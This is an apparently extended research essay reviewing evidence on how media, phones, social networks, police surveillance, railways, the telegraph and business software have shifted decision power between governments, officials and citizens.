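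Competition helps, but less reliably than the German case might suggest. Drago, Nannicini and Sobbrio (2014), in *Meet the Press*, found that a new newspaper in Italian cities between 1993 and 2010 raised turnout in local elections and made city governments more efficient, and that later newspapers mattered as well as the first. Sitting mayors were also more likely to be re-elected, and the gain in efficiency suggests that voters were rewarding better work rather than that mayors had captured the press. In France, Cagé (2014) found that a new paper could lead to less serious news and lower turnout, mainly in counties where people were much alike. When readers all want the same thing, rival papers divide one audience, and each can afford less reporting. Rivals seem to do most good when they serve people who disagree, as in German cities during the Reformation, where competing printers published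 more argument.

People also need an institution, such as an election, through which they can use information. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing randomly chosen municipalities for corruption and publishing the results. Ferraz and Finan compared municipalities audited before the 2004 elections with equally corrupt ones audited afterwards. Publication reduced electoral support for corrupt mayors, and reduced it more where a local radio station could spread the news.

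In Benin, better access to community radio made people want bed nets to protect them from malaria. *The Government Response to Informed Citizens* (2016) found that households with better access were more likely to pay for government-provided nets than to receive them free. Strömberg's model predicts instead that the government would give these households more free nets. They looked after their families better but gained no visible influence over the government.

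Commercial media may also produce too little political news, because better-informed voters benefit everyone but publishers earn nothing from that benefit. *Media Coverage and Political Accountability*, Strömberg's survey of this research, shows how regulation and public broadcasting could make up the shortfall. Germany's experience suggests that public broadcasting also needs protection from government control. After 1945 the Western Allies broke up the national network and set up regional public stations that no single government could command. When Chancellor Konrad Adenauer tried to create a national television channel under federal control, the Constitutional Court stopped him in 1961. West Germany had kept the transmitters and public funding and still prevented a government from taking control of broadcasting. This is evidence against prediction (d), although it took a lost war and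 a foreign occupation to establish the system.

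## The internet, mobile phones and state surveillance

Radio and television reached the public through a small number of transmitters, so a few people could decide what everyone else heard and saw. On the internet, almost anyone can publish. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023), in *Social media and protest participation*, name this as one of the two main differences between social media and older media, the other being that users produce the content and talk to one another. Users can therefore find out which of their neighbours plan to join a protest, which they couldn't learn from a newspaper report about a rigged election.

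Phones and social networks also leave records that a computer can search. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 staff and more than 170,000 informers to watch a population of 16 million. A government today can get much of the same information from telephone companies and social networks, with far fewer people. It may even gain from letting citizens talk. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, examined 13.2 billion posts on the Chinese network Sina Weibo. They found millions of posts about protests, which helped to predict specific events. Police can use such posts to arrive before the protesters, even if the same posts help the protesters to gather.

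### Phones, social networks and protest

Manacorda and Tesei (2020), in *Liberation Technology*, compared mobile phone coverage across Africa between 1998 and 2012 with records of where protests took place and who joined them. Phone companies tend to build first where there are many customers or wealthy ones, and people in those places might protest more anyway. Manacorda and Tesei therefore used lightning as an instrumental variable, because it damages equipment and so slowed the spread of coverage where storms were common.

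Mobile coverage affected protest only when the economy was doing badly. In an early summary of the research published by the World Economic Forum (2016), a 4% fall in GDP growth went with 16% more protest in fully covered areas than in areas with no signal. The instrument is imperfect because stormy regions also grow different crops and may suffer differently in a bad year.

Manacorda and Tesei think an economic downturn gives people more to complain about and less to lose by protesting, presumably because people without work give up no wages to march. This fits David Duvenaud's prediction that people without jobs would protest more, but it doesn't test his other prediction, that governments would then restrict them.

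The best-known study of a social network and protest is *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020). It examines the role of VKontakte (VK), Russia's most popular social network, in the protests that broke out in some cities but not others after fraud in the December 2011 parliamentary election. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and its first users were mostly his fellow students. They drew in friends and relatives at home, so VK grew faster in cities that happened to have sent many students to the university in Durov's years. The study uses the number of these students from each city as an instrument for VK's spread. Students who attended a few years earlier or later serve as a check, because they didn't give VK the same early start in their home cities.

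On the original estimates, 10% more VK users in a city raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. The *Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"* (2023) reports that the study had used the wrong coordinates for 58 of its 625 cities. With the correct coordinates, the instrument was too weak to use, and two control variables, the distances to Moscow and to Saint Petersburg, were almost perfectly correlated. When driving distances replaced straight-line distances, the estimated effects were about 4 percentage points and 18%.

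There is reason to be wary of the repair, because the researchers chose it after the corrected version of their method had failed. The margin of error on the first figure is also wide, from about 1.5 to 11 points, and a plain comparison of cities without the instrument gives only half a point. But even without the repair, using the corrected straight-line distances, cities that had sent more students in Durov's years had more protests, while cities that had sent more in other years did not. We can be fairly confident that VK increased protest, but much less confident about the size of the effect.

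There is no good evidence that VK turned people against the government. In the original paper, cities with more users gave the ruling party and its candidates more votes, but the corrected estimates are too imprecise to support much of a claim either way. VK did give opponents a place to organise. In almost every city with a protest, activists set up a VK group to share the practical details. Protests were smaller where users were split between VK and Facebook, though this was clear only in larger cities. Enikolopov and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply elsewhere, because the protests surprised the Russian government, which had no time to prepare.

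### Trust in government, with and without censorship

Third-generation (3G) mobile networks made it practical to use the web and social media on a phone. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) matched the spread of 3G with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. On average, people approved of their government less as coverage grew.

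3G access lowered people's approval of their governments partly because they learned about corruption. After scandals such as the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of documents about secretive offshore companies, people in regions with 3G became more likely to think their government was corrupt. In the few countries with the least corruption, better 3G coverage raised approval. This suggests that people were learning something true about their governments, not simply becoming more cynical.

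Approval did not fall in countries that censored the internet, and it fell most in those that controlled newspapers and television but left the internet fairly open. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Mixed Censorship Model Is a Boon for Online Activism* (2020), which reports a lecture by Zhuravskaya, gives Russia as an example of this mixture. Russia has since blocked Facebook, Instagram and many independent news sites, so it now looks more like the countries where 3G made no difference. In 2025 Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries on internet freedom, reported a worldwide decline for the fifteenth year in a row. The average effect that Guriev and colleagues found may therefore be larger than the effect of mobile internet today.

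The comparison may mislead because people in countries with heavy censorship may be afraid to tell a pollster what they think, so their approval could stay high in surveys even if their opinion had changed. An experiment in China partly avoids this problem by giving uncensored access to only some people in the same place. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, offered students at Beijing universities free software for getting past the censors and followed them for 18 months.

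Free access alone did not lead the students to look for politically sensitive news. Chen and Yang then gave some of them a temporary incentive to read foreign news, and many kept reading after it ended, having apparently underestimated the value of that news. According to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary of the experiment by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, newly exposed students were 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong. They were also more pessimistic about China's economy and government, and 64% more likely to consider studying abroad, which would take them away from the government's decisions without changing those decisions.

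Students passed on only a little of what they learned to others. Chen and Yang combined this with the low initial demand in a simple model and concluded that China's censorship could survive even if many citizens gained access to the open internet, because most wouldn't look for censored information and those who did would tell few others.

Chinese censors' deletions also fit the Russian finding that organising matters more than criticism. For *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts submitted their own posts to Chinese websites and recorded which ones appeared. Censors often let through harsh criticism of officials but removed posts about events that could bring people onto the streets. In a 2017 study, the same researchers estimated that the government fabricated about 448 million social media comments a year, most of them cheerful distractions rather than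 arguments with critics.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Blocking posts prevents some protests, but police can also try to identify the organisers. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied Chinese police purchases of facial recognition software, which matches a face on camera to a name. They combined data on 9,267 incidents of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts. Unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, led to more purchases in the following quarter.

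Whether the purchases reduced later unrest is harder to measure, because police bought the software where they expected trouble. Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people protest, and compared its effect on unrest across prefectures. Where police purchases of facial recognition exceeded the average by a typical difference between prefectures, weather that encourages protest had about a quarter less effect. Where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other parts of local government.

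The estimated one-quarter reduction is only marginally statistically significant in the simplest version of the analysis, though it is clearer with more controls. The weather is random, but police did not choose at random where to buy the software, so prefectures with more of it may have controlled unrest better for other reasons. The record of incidents also comes from news reports, which police who buy facial recognition may discourage. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity, so censorship is a less likely explanation.

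A year after buying the software, police departments hired fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is relevant to the dependence premise because a government that needs fewer officers has less to fear if they refuse to act against a crowd. However, the evidence covers only new hires, and governments still need people to make arrests.

Firms that won police contracts after local unrest also produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half, and some of these were for ordinary commercial customers. The firms became three times as likely to start exporting. Unrest led to purchases that strengthened both the police and the AI industry, which could then sell the police better tools. This is some of the best evidence for prediction (c), that a change in one system reinforces changes in others. Beraja and colleagues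 do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI. Party officials and the police also decided how to use the software, so power stayed with people.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, presented in August 2026, uses 8.2 million street-view images to map cameras in Chinese cities and compares them with 136,330 protests. Cities that had bought facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras without facial recognition had no reliable effect on a city's total. In the most heavily watched places they reduced protests within about 200 metres, but some of those protests may have moved a street or two away. The paper's proposed explanation is that cameras make people careful about where they gather, while facial recognition lets the police find organisers before a crowd forms. The result supports the earlier finding by Beraja and colleagues, though the link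 between software and protest in this study is a correlation. All of this evidence concerns an earlier generation of AI, which could match faces but couldn't interpret a conversation.

Cameras may also help a government by reducing crime. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Keeping an eye on the villain* that between 2014 and 2019, crime fell faster in Chinese cities with denser camera networks, and people there felt safer and were more satisfied with the government. They used the presence of local camera manufacturers as an instrument for the number of cameras each city installed. If the result is right, surveillance can reduce the wish to protest as well as the opportunity, because it gives people safety they want without giving them any say in government.

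Police tools have also become more specialised. Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* describes software from the Chinese company Dahua that detects banners. None of these studies covers language models, which could read the messages of a whole city and pick out the people most likely to organise others.

### Whether protest changes who decides

A large protest shows that people can organise, but the government may carry on as before. In Russia, Vladimir Putin won the presidency again three months after the protests of December 2011. The government brought back direct elections for regional governors, which gave voters more formal authority. But candidates needed signatures from local councillors, most of whom belonged to the ruling party, so the party largely kept real authority over who could stand. Parliament also sharply raised the fines for unauthorised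 protest. Durov sold his shares in VK and left the company in 2014, and said he had refused to give the security service data about Ukrainian protest groups.

The political scientist Erica Chenoweth counts campaigns that try to remove a national leader or win independence, and records how many succeed. The success rate comes closer to measuring decision power than crowd size does. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that about 65% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, compared with fewer than 34% after 2010. Average peak participation also fell, from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010.

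The success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell as phones and social media spread, but these technologies could have lowered the rate without weakening existing movements, by helping others to form that were less likely to succeed. Suppose 20 movements form in a decade when organising is difficult, and 12 succeed. If phones then allow another 30 to form, and 5 of these succeed, the success rate drops from 60% to 34% even though successes rise from 12 to 17. Something like this may well have happened, because more nonviolent campaigns began in the 2010s than in any earlier decade. But armed campaigns also became less successful, and fewer than one in ten succeeded after 2010. This suggests that governments had become better at surviving challenges of every kind.

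In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci offered another explanation. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging transport, money and speakers, and in doing so built an organisation that could negotiate and change tactics. A movement that fills a square within days has not had to build such an organisation. Chenoweth argues that recent movements also rely heavily on marches and neglect strikes. This matters for the dependence premise because strikes, unlike most marches, withhold something a government needs.

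Some well-known cases show how far a protest's immediate result can differ from its effect on who governs.

| Protest | What the protesters got | Who decided afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | The president resigned | The army, then an elected president, then the army again from 2013 |
| Russia, 2011–12 | Elections for governors, with controls on who could stand | The same leadership |
| Hong Kong, 2019 | The government withdrew a bill allowing extradition to mainland China | Beijing, more directly than before |
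| Belarus, 2020 | Almost nothing | The same president |
| China, 2022 | The government dropped most of its COVID restrictions within weeks | The same leadership |
| Nepal, 2025 | The prime minister resigned and a ban on social media ended | An interim government, with a new election to follow |

Egypt is the only one of these cases where researchers have measured the effect on a privileged group in much detail. In *The Power of the Street* (2017), Acemoglu, Hassan and Tahoun found that shares in politically connected companies did worse when protests in Tahrir Square grew. Investors evidently expected the protests to reduce these companies' privileges. Messages on Twitter came before the protests but had no separate effect on share prices. So people gained influence when they protested in person, and the army took much of it back two years later.

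The protests in China may not have been what ended the Covid restrictions. People held up blank sheets of paper in several cities in November 2022 and the restrictions ended soon after, but the virus was already spreading and the economy was suffering. Even if the protests were decisive, they changed one policy and left the leadership free to make the next decision alone. Nepal is a better example of phones helping to change who governs. Young protesters there used the chat platform Discord to discuss who should lead the interim government. But a few famous cases can't establish how often this happens, and the protesters in all six cases lived under governments that still needed their work and taxes.

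### Voters in established democracies

In a democracy people can remove a government without mass protests, so votes and politicians' behaviour are more useful evidence than protests. Guriev and colleagues found that as 3G spread in Europe, governing parties lost votes and anti-establishment populists gained them, while other opposition parties gained none. Voters used their formal authority to punish governments, which is a form of dispersal, but we can't tell from this whether the parties they turned to gave them more say.

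*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2023) covers 496 articles. In autocracies and new democracies, digital media use was often associated with more political participation and better access to information. In established democracies, it was more often associated with lower trust, more populism and sharper division. Most of the articles report correlations. The outcomes are also only loosely related to decision power, and lower trust can be a healthy response to a bad government.

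The largest experiments suggest that one person's use of a social network has little effect on that person's politics. In a study of some 35,000 users, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid some to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 American election and compared them with users who stayed. Leaving had almost no effect on whether people voted or how polarised they were, though it reduced their political participation online. But the experiment could not detect effects that reached everyone, such as a change in which candidates stood or what newspapers reported.

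Research in Brazil tests more directly whether connected voters get more from their representatives. *Social Media and the Behavior of Politicians* (Bessone, Campante and colleagues, 2022) tracked members of Congress as 3G reached different municipalities. The members became more active on Facebook towards connected places where they already had support, but they mentioned those places less in speeches and sent them less money. Strömberg found the opposite for radio in the United States in the 1930s, when governors sent more relief to counties with more listeners. One possible reason is that politicians can keep supporters loyal with Facebook posts, which cost far less than a road or a clinic. If so, these voters had less influence over what their representatives did, even though they heard from them more often.

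## Railways and the telegraph: governing from a distance

A government has to find out what its own officials are doing. A minister can't watch a customs officer a thousand miles away, who may take bribes, neglect his work or follow a policy of his own. This is an agency problem, the difficulty of getting a distant or unobserved subordinate to do what the superior wants. In the nineteenth century the telegraph eased this problem by carrying messages, and railways did so by carrying letters, account books and inspectors.

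Supervising distant officials was a severe problem in the early United States, according to *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem* (Mastrorocco and Teso, 2026). Customs collectors sometimes undervalued imports to attract ships to their ports, which increased the fees they earned. Land Office inspectors typically visited each local branch only once a year. The man who ran the New York custom house from 1829 to 1838 took an estimated $1 million or more through bribes and embezzlement.

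Rulers who can't monitor their officials have often appointed people they already trust, such as friends, relatives and party loyalists. Max Weber called such states patrimonial, in contrast to bureaucratic states, which hire on merit and follow fixed rules. Loyal officials need less monitoring, but they are scarce, and a new leader wants to bring in his own. When the US presidency changed parties in 1861, 72% of federal employees left. Personal ties can also protect officials who do bad work. *The Costs of Patronage* (Xu 2017) found that while British colonial governors had a connection to their superior in London, they were more likely to be promoted to a better-paid colony and they granted more tax exemptions.

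### Why better monitoring can tighten or loosen control

Suppose a customs collector who values cargoes on the spot saves the treasury $10,000 a year compared with referring every dispute to the capital. If nobody checks on him, he steals $15,000 a year, and the treasury would do better to decide the disputes itself or have no office there. Then a railway lets an inspector visit every month, and the collector dares to steal only $3,000. Letting him decide is now worth 10,000 − 3,000 = $7,000 a year. Because the capital can now watch him, it gives him more discretion.

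But the railway also makes it quicker to refer disputes to the capital. If this reduces the saving from local decisions to $2,000, the treasury loses $1,000 a year by letting the collector decide, so it takes the decisions back. The result depends on whether the technology does more to expose dishonest officials or to inform the people above them. A rival theory, developed mainly for firms, leaves dishonesty out and predicts that cheaper communication moves decisions to the centre.

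Officials can lose discretion even when the ruler's main concern is their dishonesty. Garfias and Sellars (2021) argue that a ruler who can't observe the local economy may give tax collectors autonomy as an incentive to perform well. Once he can see what a district ought to yield, he can punish collectors who fall short instead, so he tightens his control and keeps more of the revenue.

### Federal officials in nineteenth-century America

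From 1817 the American government published a list of its employees every two years. Mastrorocco and Teso digitised the lists up to 1905, which give the jobs, pay, workplaces and birthplaces of 304,441 different people. The number of employees in the data rose from 917 in 1817 to 5,856 in 1859 and 79,835 in 1905. The share of counties with at least one of these employees was only about 15% until 1859, but reached about 60% by 1905. The data leave out the army, the courts and the Post Office, so many of the counties with no employee in the data probably still had a postmaster.

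Railways could have caused this growth without helping anyone monitor officials. Companies built lines where they expected business, and a busy county has more trade to tax. Mastrorocco and Teso therefore use changes in travel time to Washington caused by railway building elsewhere. They control for the amount of track in each county and for its market access, a measure of how cheaply it could trade with the rest of the country.

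Two Ohio counties, Medina and Adams, show how this works. Neither got any track between 1840 and 1860, and distant lines improved their access to markets by almost the same amount. But in the 1840s the journey to Washington became 20% shorter from Medina and only 4% shorter from Adams. In the 1850s it became another 33% shorter from Medina and 48% shorter from Adams. If federal offices tended to open first in places like Medina and later in places like Adams, shorter journeys to Washington are a likelier reason than trade.

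With all the controls, a one-unit fall in the logarithm of travel time raised the chance of a federal presence in a county by 12 percentage points. Average travel time fell by about 0.6 log units (45%) between 1820 and 1860 and by about 1.2 (70%) between 1820 and 1900, which implies gains of about 7 and 14 points. Calculating county by county, Mastrorocco and Teso estimate that without the fall in travel time, the share of counties with a federal presence would have been 7.3 points lower in 1860 and 14.5 points lower in 1900. The 1900 figure amounts to about 400 counties, nearly a quarter of those with federal staff. Without the controls for local track and market access, the estimated effect is almost twice as large.

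A faster route to Washington might still have helped a county's economy in ways that the market access measure misses. To check this, Mastrorocco and Teso included travel time to eight other cities in their analysis, among them New York, Chicago and New Orleans. These cities were much more important for trade than Washington, but shorter travel times to them made no difference to federal presence.

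This check also helps with the problem that neighbouring counties are not independent. A new line through the Appalachians shortened the trip to Washington for hundreds of counties at once, but the margins of error treat each county as separate evidence, so they are probably too narrow. Travel times to the other cities also vary smoothly across the map, so if similarity between neighbours were producing the result, at least some of those cities should have produced false results too.

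It is less certain how many federal offices the whole country would have had without railways. The comparison shows that counties with faster links to Washington gained federal offices relative to other counties. The national total can't have been fixed, because federal employment grew so much, but the estimate can't separate offices that railways added from offices that they moved.

### Tax collectors, managers and relatives

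If better monitoring caused the growth, the effect should have been largest where officials were hardest to watch. Federal revenue came mainly from customs duties and from taxes on goods such as tobacco and liquor. The tax depended on the officer's valuation of the goods, which nobody in Washington could observe. When travel time fell by one standard deviation (about 55%), the chance that a county had a tax office rose by about 22 percentage points. There was no clear effect on offices of the War, Navy or Interior departments. Faster travel also brought more clerks and managers, but not more manual workers, whose output was easier to count.

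The result on managers matters most for decision power. Among counties with the same number of federal employees, the same kind of fall in travel time raised the chance that at least one employee was a manager by about 12 percentage points, from an average of 32%. This is hard to explain if railways mainly helped Washington solve local problems itself, since local managers would then have been less useful. It fits the case of the customs collector whom the treasury could trust with more decisions once it could inspect his books. Washington's reach and its local managers' discretion seem to have grown together.

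That conclusion needs some caution because the margin of error runs from almost nothing to about 24 points, even before allowing for similarities between neighbours. The lists also record only job titles, so the chief of a local office would count as a manager even if Washington overruled their decisions every week.

National totals show a similar change over time. In an earlier working paper with the same main title, Mastrorocco and Teso (2023) counted managers inside and outside Washington. The number outside was about the same in 1859 as in 1817, while the number inside had grown by about 80%. By 1905 the number outside had roughly tripled. But the number inside had also grown, and faster than it had before 1859, so local managers' share of the total may not have risen.

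Personal ties also seem to have mattered less where the journey to Washington became shorter. About 61% of clerks and managers normally left within two years, but turnover was 10 points lower in counties with typically shorter travel times. The share of employees who had the same surname as a colleague was about 4 points lower, a large difference given an average of only 4%. Shared surnames are a crude measure of family connections, since unrelated people can have the same name. These comparisons also cover only counties that had federal staff, and railways helped to determine which counties those were. The lower share of matching surnames may therefore partly reflect newly opened offices, whose chiefs had had little time to hire relatives.

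After the Civil War, the federal government employed far fewer people born in the former Confederate states, relative to population, than people born elsewhere. But a typical fall in a county's travel time raised the share of Southern-born employees there by 14 points, from an average of 26%. Before the war, travel time made no difference. Washington appears to have been more willing to employ people it distrusted where it could check on them, so monitoring opened government jobs to a group that loyalty tests would have kept out.

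The weakening of patronage networks seems to offer limited support for prediction (b), that people lose power when a technology makes them less necessary. Politicians had relied on loyal friends and relatives to run distant offices, and those connections lost influence as politicians came to need them less. But the government's need for people in general was growing rapidly. Railways let it supervise more clerks and collectors but did not do their work.

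The effect on citizens is less clear. The extra managers were federal appointees who answered to Washington, and a tobacco grower in Ohio had no more say over them than over officials there. But counties with a federal presence also tended to have more state and local government employees, so there is no sign that federal officials were displacing elected local governments. This is only a correlation, and both kinds of government may have grown for the same reasons.

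The published study relies entirely on railways. The 2023 working paper also used the spread of the telegraph between 1845 and 1852, and found that lower travel and communication costs went with more federal presence, more local managers and less turnover. The telegraph offers only a short period to study, because by 1852 every major American town was connected, leaving no unconnected group for comparison. To learn what faster messages do without faster travel, we need evidence from places where a cable arrived but the journey still took weeks.

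### School inspectors in Sweden

Railways had a different effect on local discretion when the government was monitoring people it had not appointed. Sweden's education law of 1842 made each parish run and pay for at least one school. The government wanted permanent schools with proper buildings, but many parishes preferred cheaper schools that moved from place to place. Local priests mainly wanted children to learn the catechism, while the government wanted them to study history and geography as well. In 1861 parliament decided to appoint national inspectors.

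*Railroads and Reform* (Cermeño, Enflo and Lindvall, 2021) compared 170 church districts in 1868, when the railway network was still incomplete. In a simple comparison, the share of children in permanent schools was about 17 points higher where the inspector could arrive by train, against an average of 35%. A station in the district made little difference unless the inspector also had one near his home, and it is hard to see why a station near his home would affect a distant parish except through his visits. Districts with planned but unbuilt lines had no more permanent schools than others. The study covers a single year, so it can't show whether parishes changed their minds after a line opened. Its evidence on the curriculum is weaker.

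The inspectors could only give advice and report bad schools to the ministry. They could not overrule a parish, and the law still allowed parishes to choose the cheaper kind of school. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the parishes kept their formal authority but lost some real authority.

The American and Swedish results are compatible. The US federal government could dismiss managers who misused their discretion, so better monitoring made it safer to give them more. Swedish parishes had their own money and views, and the government used better information to push them towards its policy. This is a guess based on only two countries, but easier monitoring may lead governments to give more discretion to their own staff and less to anyone else.

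People under inspection could use new technology too. The son of a Swedish stationmaster remembered that in the late nineteenth century his father ran to the telephone to warn the schools as soon as the inspector had left the station.

### The telegraph in empires

Officials on the edge of an empire sometimes seized whole countries without asking the capital. Anderson (2024), in *Inadvertent Expansion*, collected 251 cases between 1816 and 2014 in which a great power took foreign territory by coercion and the records show who ordered it. In 55 of them (22%), people on the spot acted without approval, and the capital accepted the result afterwards. The unauthorised share was 8% where the territory had a telegraph station and 38% where it had none.

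The telegraph spread while governments were changing in many other ways, and it reached places near the capital first. Controlling for the year, the distance from the capital, the strength of the state and several other factors shrinks the gap from 30 points to 23, which is still large. The main weakness is that the data include only acquisitions that lasted. If leaders in the capital learned of a seizure by telegraph within hours and cancelled it, the data would omit it. The telegraph may therefore have helped governments to reverse unauthorised conquests as well as to prevent them. Either way, leaders in the capital gained real authority, but their officials may have attempted such conquests as often as before.

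One of Anderson's cases is the Zulu kingdom. In December 1878 Sir Bartle Frere, the British governor at the Cape, sent the Zulu king an ultimatum designed to start a war that the government in London wanted to avoid. No cable reached South Africa until late 1879. The colonial secretary, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, complained that he could not control Frere without a telegraph and might not manage it with one. His doubt was reasonable, since ten of the unauthorised conquests took place where there was a telegraph station, and Japanese officers seized Manchuria in 1931 and 1932 although Tokyo could easily send them orders.

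Everyday administration seems to have changed much less. Fletcher (2012), in *Communicating Empire*, used the official correspondence of Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, to test the common view that the telegraph gave colonial governments tighter control. A letter between Ceylon and London took about a month each way, so the governor usually acted first and reported afterwards, and London could then approve or complain. A telegram took about four hours, so in principle the governor could now ask for permission, and the colonial secretary could stop him before he acted.

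Governors did sometimes use telegrams in this way. In May 1873 one governor cabled London about payments he proposed to make to discharged riflemen, a week before the bill was due to pass. But officials still communicated mainly by letter. They sent more letters than telegrams, used letters for every kind of business, and often repeated in a letter what they had already sent by wire. The administration had built its procedures around long, reasoned letters that several people could read and comment on, and a telegram of a few words made sense only to someone who already knew the case. Fletcher concludes that the telegraph had a limited role and did not transform colonial government.

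This is good evidence about how officials worked, but weaker evidence about who made the decisions. A single telegram forbidding a new tax could matter more than a thousand letters about pensions and leave. A governor who knows that London can reach him by evening may also avoid plans that London would dislike, and no message would record this. Ceylon was also a long-established colony whose governors had few opportunities to start wars. Anderson's results are therefore easy to reconcile with Fletcher's. A capital can stop a rare and dangerous decision by cable, but running a colony that way would require somebody in London with the time to read about every bridge and magistrate.

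In an early-stage conference paper, Hill (2010) tested whether the British Colonial Office kept distant governors honest by paying them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that dismissal would hurt. If it did, the telegraph should have allowed it to pay them less, since it could catch and replace a bad governor sooner. Using salaries from 1864 to 1911 and the dates when cables reached each colony, Hill concluded that London relied mainly on giving people in the colonies a stake in how they were governed, and so a reason to watch the governor themselves, rather than on high pay.

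The pay test is weak evidence about governors' discretion, because salaries change slowly and London could have sent a governor more orders without paying him less. The dates when colonies gained self-government are more useful. Nova Scotia, Canada, New South Wales, Victoria and New Zealand gained control of their domestic affairs between 1848 and 1856, a decade or more before the first lasting Atlantic cable of 1866. So Britain gave up much of its power over these colonies while messages still took weeks or months, and the cables did not lead it to take that power back. The power went to settlers, while colonies with few settlers, such as Ceylon and the Gold Coast, were still run by governors whom London appointed. Indigenous peoples usually had little or no say under either arrangement.

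## Computers inside firms: who decides

Computers can speed up communication, as the telegraph did when it let London answer a governor's questions sooner. They can also give people the information to decide without asking, as a good enough handbook might have done for the governor. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) illustrates these two effects with ambassadors and nurses. Ambassadors could once decide even matters of war and peace, because consulting the government at home took too long, but today they mostly follow instructions. A nurse with a computer, on the other hand, can diagnose many complaints that used to require a doctor.

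Bloom and colleagues separated two kinds of technology that most earlier research had treated as one, often by counting computers. Information-access technology helps a person find out what a decision requires, as the nurse's computer does. Communication technology makes it easier to pass questions and orders between people, as the ambassador's telephone does. They expected information-access technology to move decisions down to subordinates and communication technology to move them up, and tested this on about 1,000 manufacturing firms.

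### Knowing the answer or asking for it

Their theory comes from a model that Luis Garicano, a co-author, published in 2000. In the model, a firm faces a stream of problems, and training every worker to solve all of them is expensive. Workers therefore learn to solve the common ones and ask a manager about the rest. If they learned the rare ones instead, they would ask much more often, and the firm would pay for more of the managers' time.

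Suppose we line up all the kinds of problem in a factory from the commonest to the rarest, on a scale from 0 to 1. Workers learn everything up to a point z, which measures their autonomy. Learning costs a per unit, so training a worker costs a × z. F(z) is the share of problems arising in practice that the worker can then solve, and 1 − F(z) is the share that goes to a manager. Each question takes h of a manager's time, and M is the cost of that time. The firm chooses z to minimise

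a × z + h × M × (1 − F(z))

At the best choice of z, teaching workers one more kind of problem costs exactly as much as the managers' time it saves. To get actual numbers, assume that 1 − F(z) = (1 − z)². The best choice is then

z = 1 − a ÷ (2 × h × M)

If a = 0.4, h = 0.5 and M = 1, then z = 0.6, so workers learn to solve the most common 60% of problem types. These make up 84% of the problems they meet, and managers handle the remaining 0.4² = 16%. Each question takes half a unit of a manager's time, so 1,000 workers need 1,000 × 0.16 × 0.5 = 80 managers.

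| Change | a | h | z | Problems workers solve | Managers per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 84% | 80 |
| Learning becomes twice as cheap | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 96% | 20 |
| Asking becomes twice as cheap | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 36% | 160 |
| Both become twice as cheap | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 84% | 40 |

Workers make more decisions when learning gets easier and fewer when asking gets easier. If both take half as much effort, workers decide as much as before, so we can't tell who decides by counting a firm's computers. The number of managers in the third row depends on the assumption that each question takes half as long but workers ask four times as many. If the number of questions had risen less, the firm would have needed fewer than 160 managers, and possibly fewer than 80.

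A tool may also reduce the cost of training managers. If training accounts for 0.4 of a manager's total cost of 1, halving learning costs for everyone reduces M to 0.8. Workers still gain autonomy, but z rises only to 0.75, compared with 0.8 if M had stayed at 1.

The same reasoning applies one level up, where the plant manager takes the worker's place and head office takes the plant manager's. In the model, a person has to solve every problem at both levels, but that may no longer be true with advanced AI.

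### A thousand manufacturers

In the summer of 2006, interviewers working for the London School of Economics spoke by phone with managers of manufacturing plants for about 45 minutes each. Bloom and colleagues matched about 1,000 of the firms to records of their software. The firms were in the United States, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and the typical plant had about 150 employees.

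The interviewers asked plant managers how much they could invest without head office's permission. They also asked who decided on hiring a permanent shop-floor worker, introducing a new product, and sales and marketing, and scored each of these answers from 1 (head office) to 5 (the plant manager). If managers needed head office's approval, the interviewers asked how often they got it. An answer scored 3 if, for example, head office agreed to 80% or 90% of hires. The measure is therefore closer to real authority than a written spending limit would be, although one of the four questions is about such a limit.

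To measure workers' autonomy, the interviewers asked plant managers who set the pace of work and who allocated tasks. Workers counted as autonomous only if they mostly decided both, which was true in less than 8% of firms. The workers themselves might have answered differently.

Bloom and colleagues use two kinds of software to represent information access. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software keeps a firm's orders, stocks, machine failures and finances in one database. If a fire closes an exhaust factory's filter supplier, the plant manager can use ERP to see how many filters are left, which orders are most urgent and who else sells filters. Computer-aided design and manufacturing software (CAD/CAM) lets the production team design parts and program the machines that make them, with less help from engineers. Bloom and colleagues use intranets to represent communication technology,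 and identified them by the dedicated data lines that firms rented to connect their sites.

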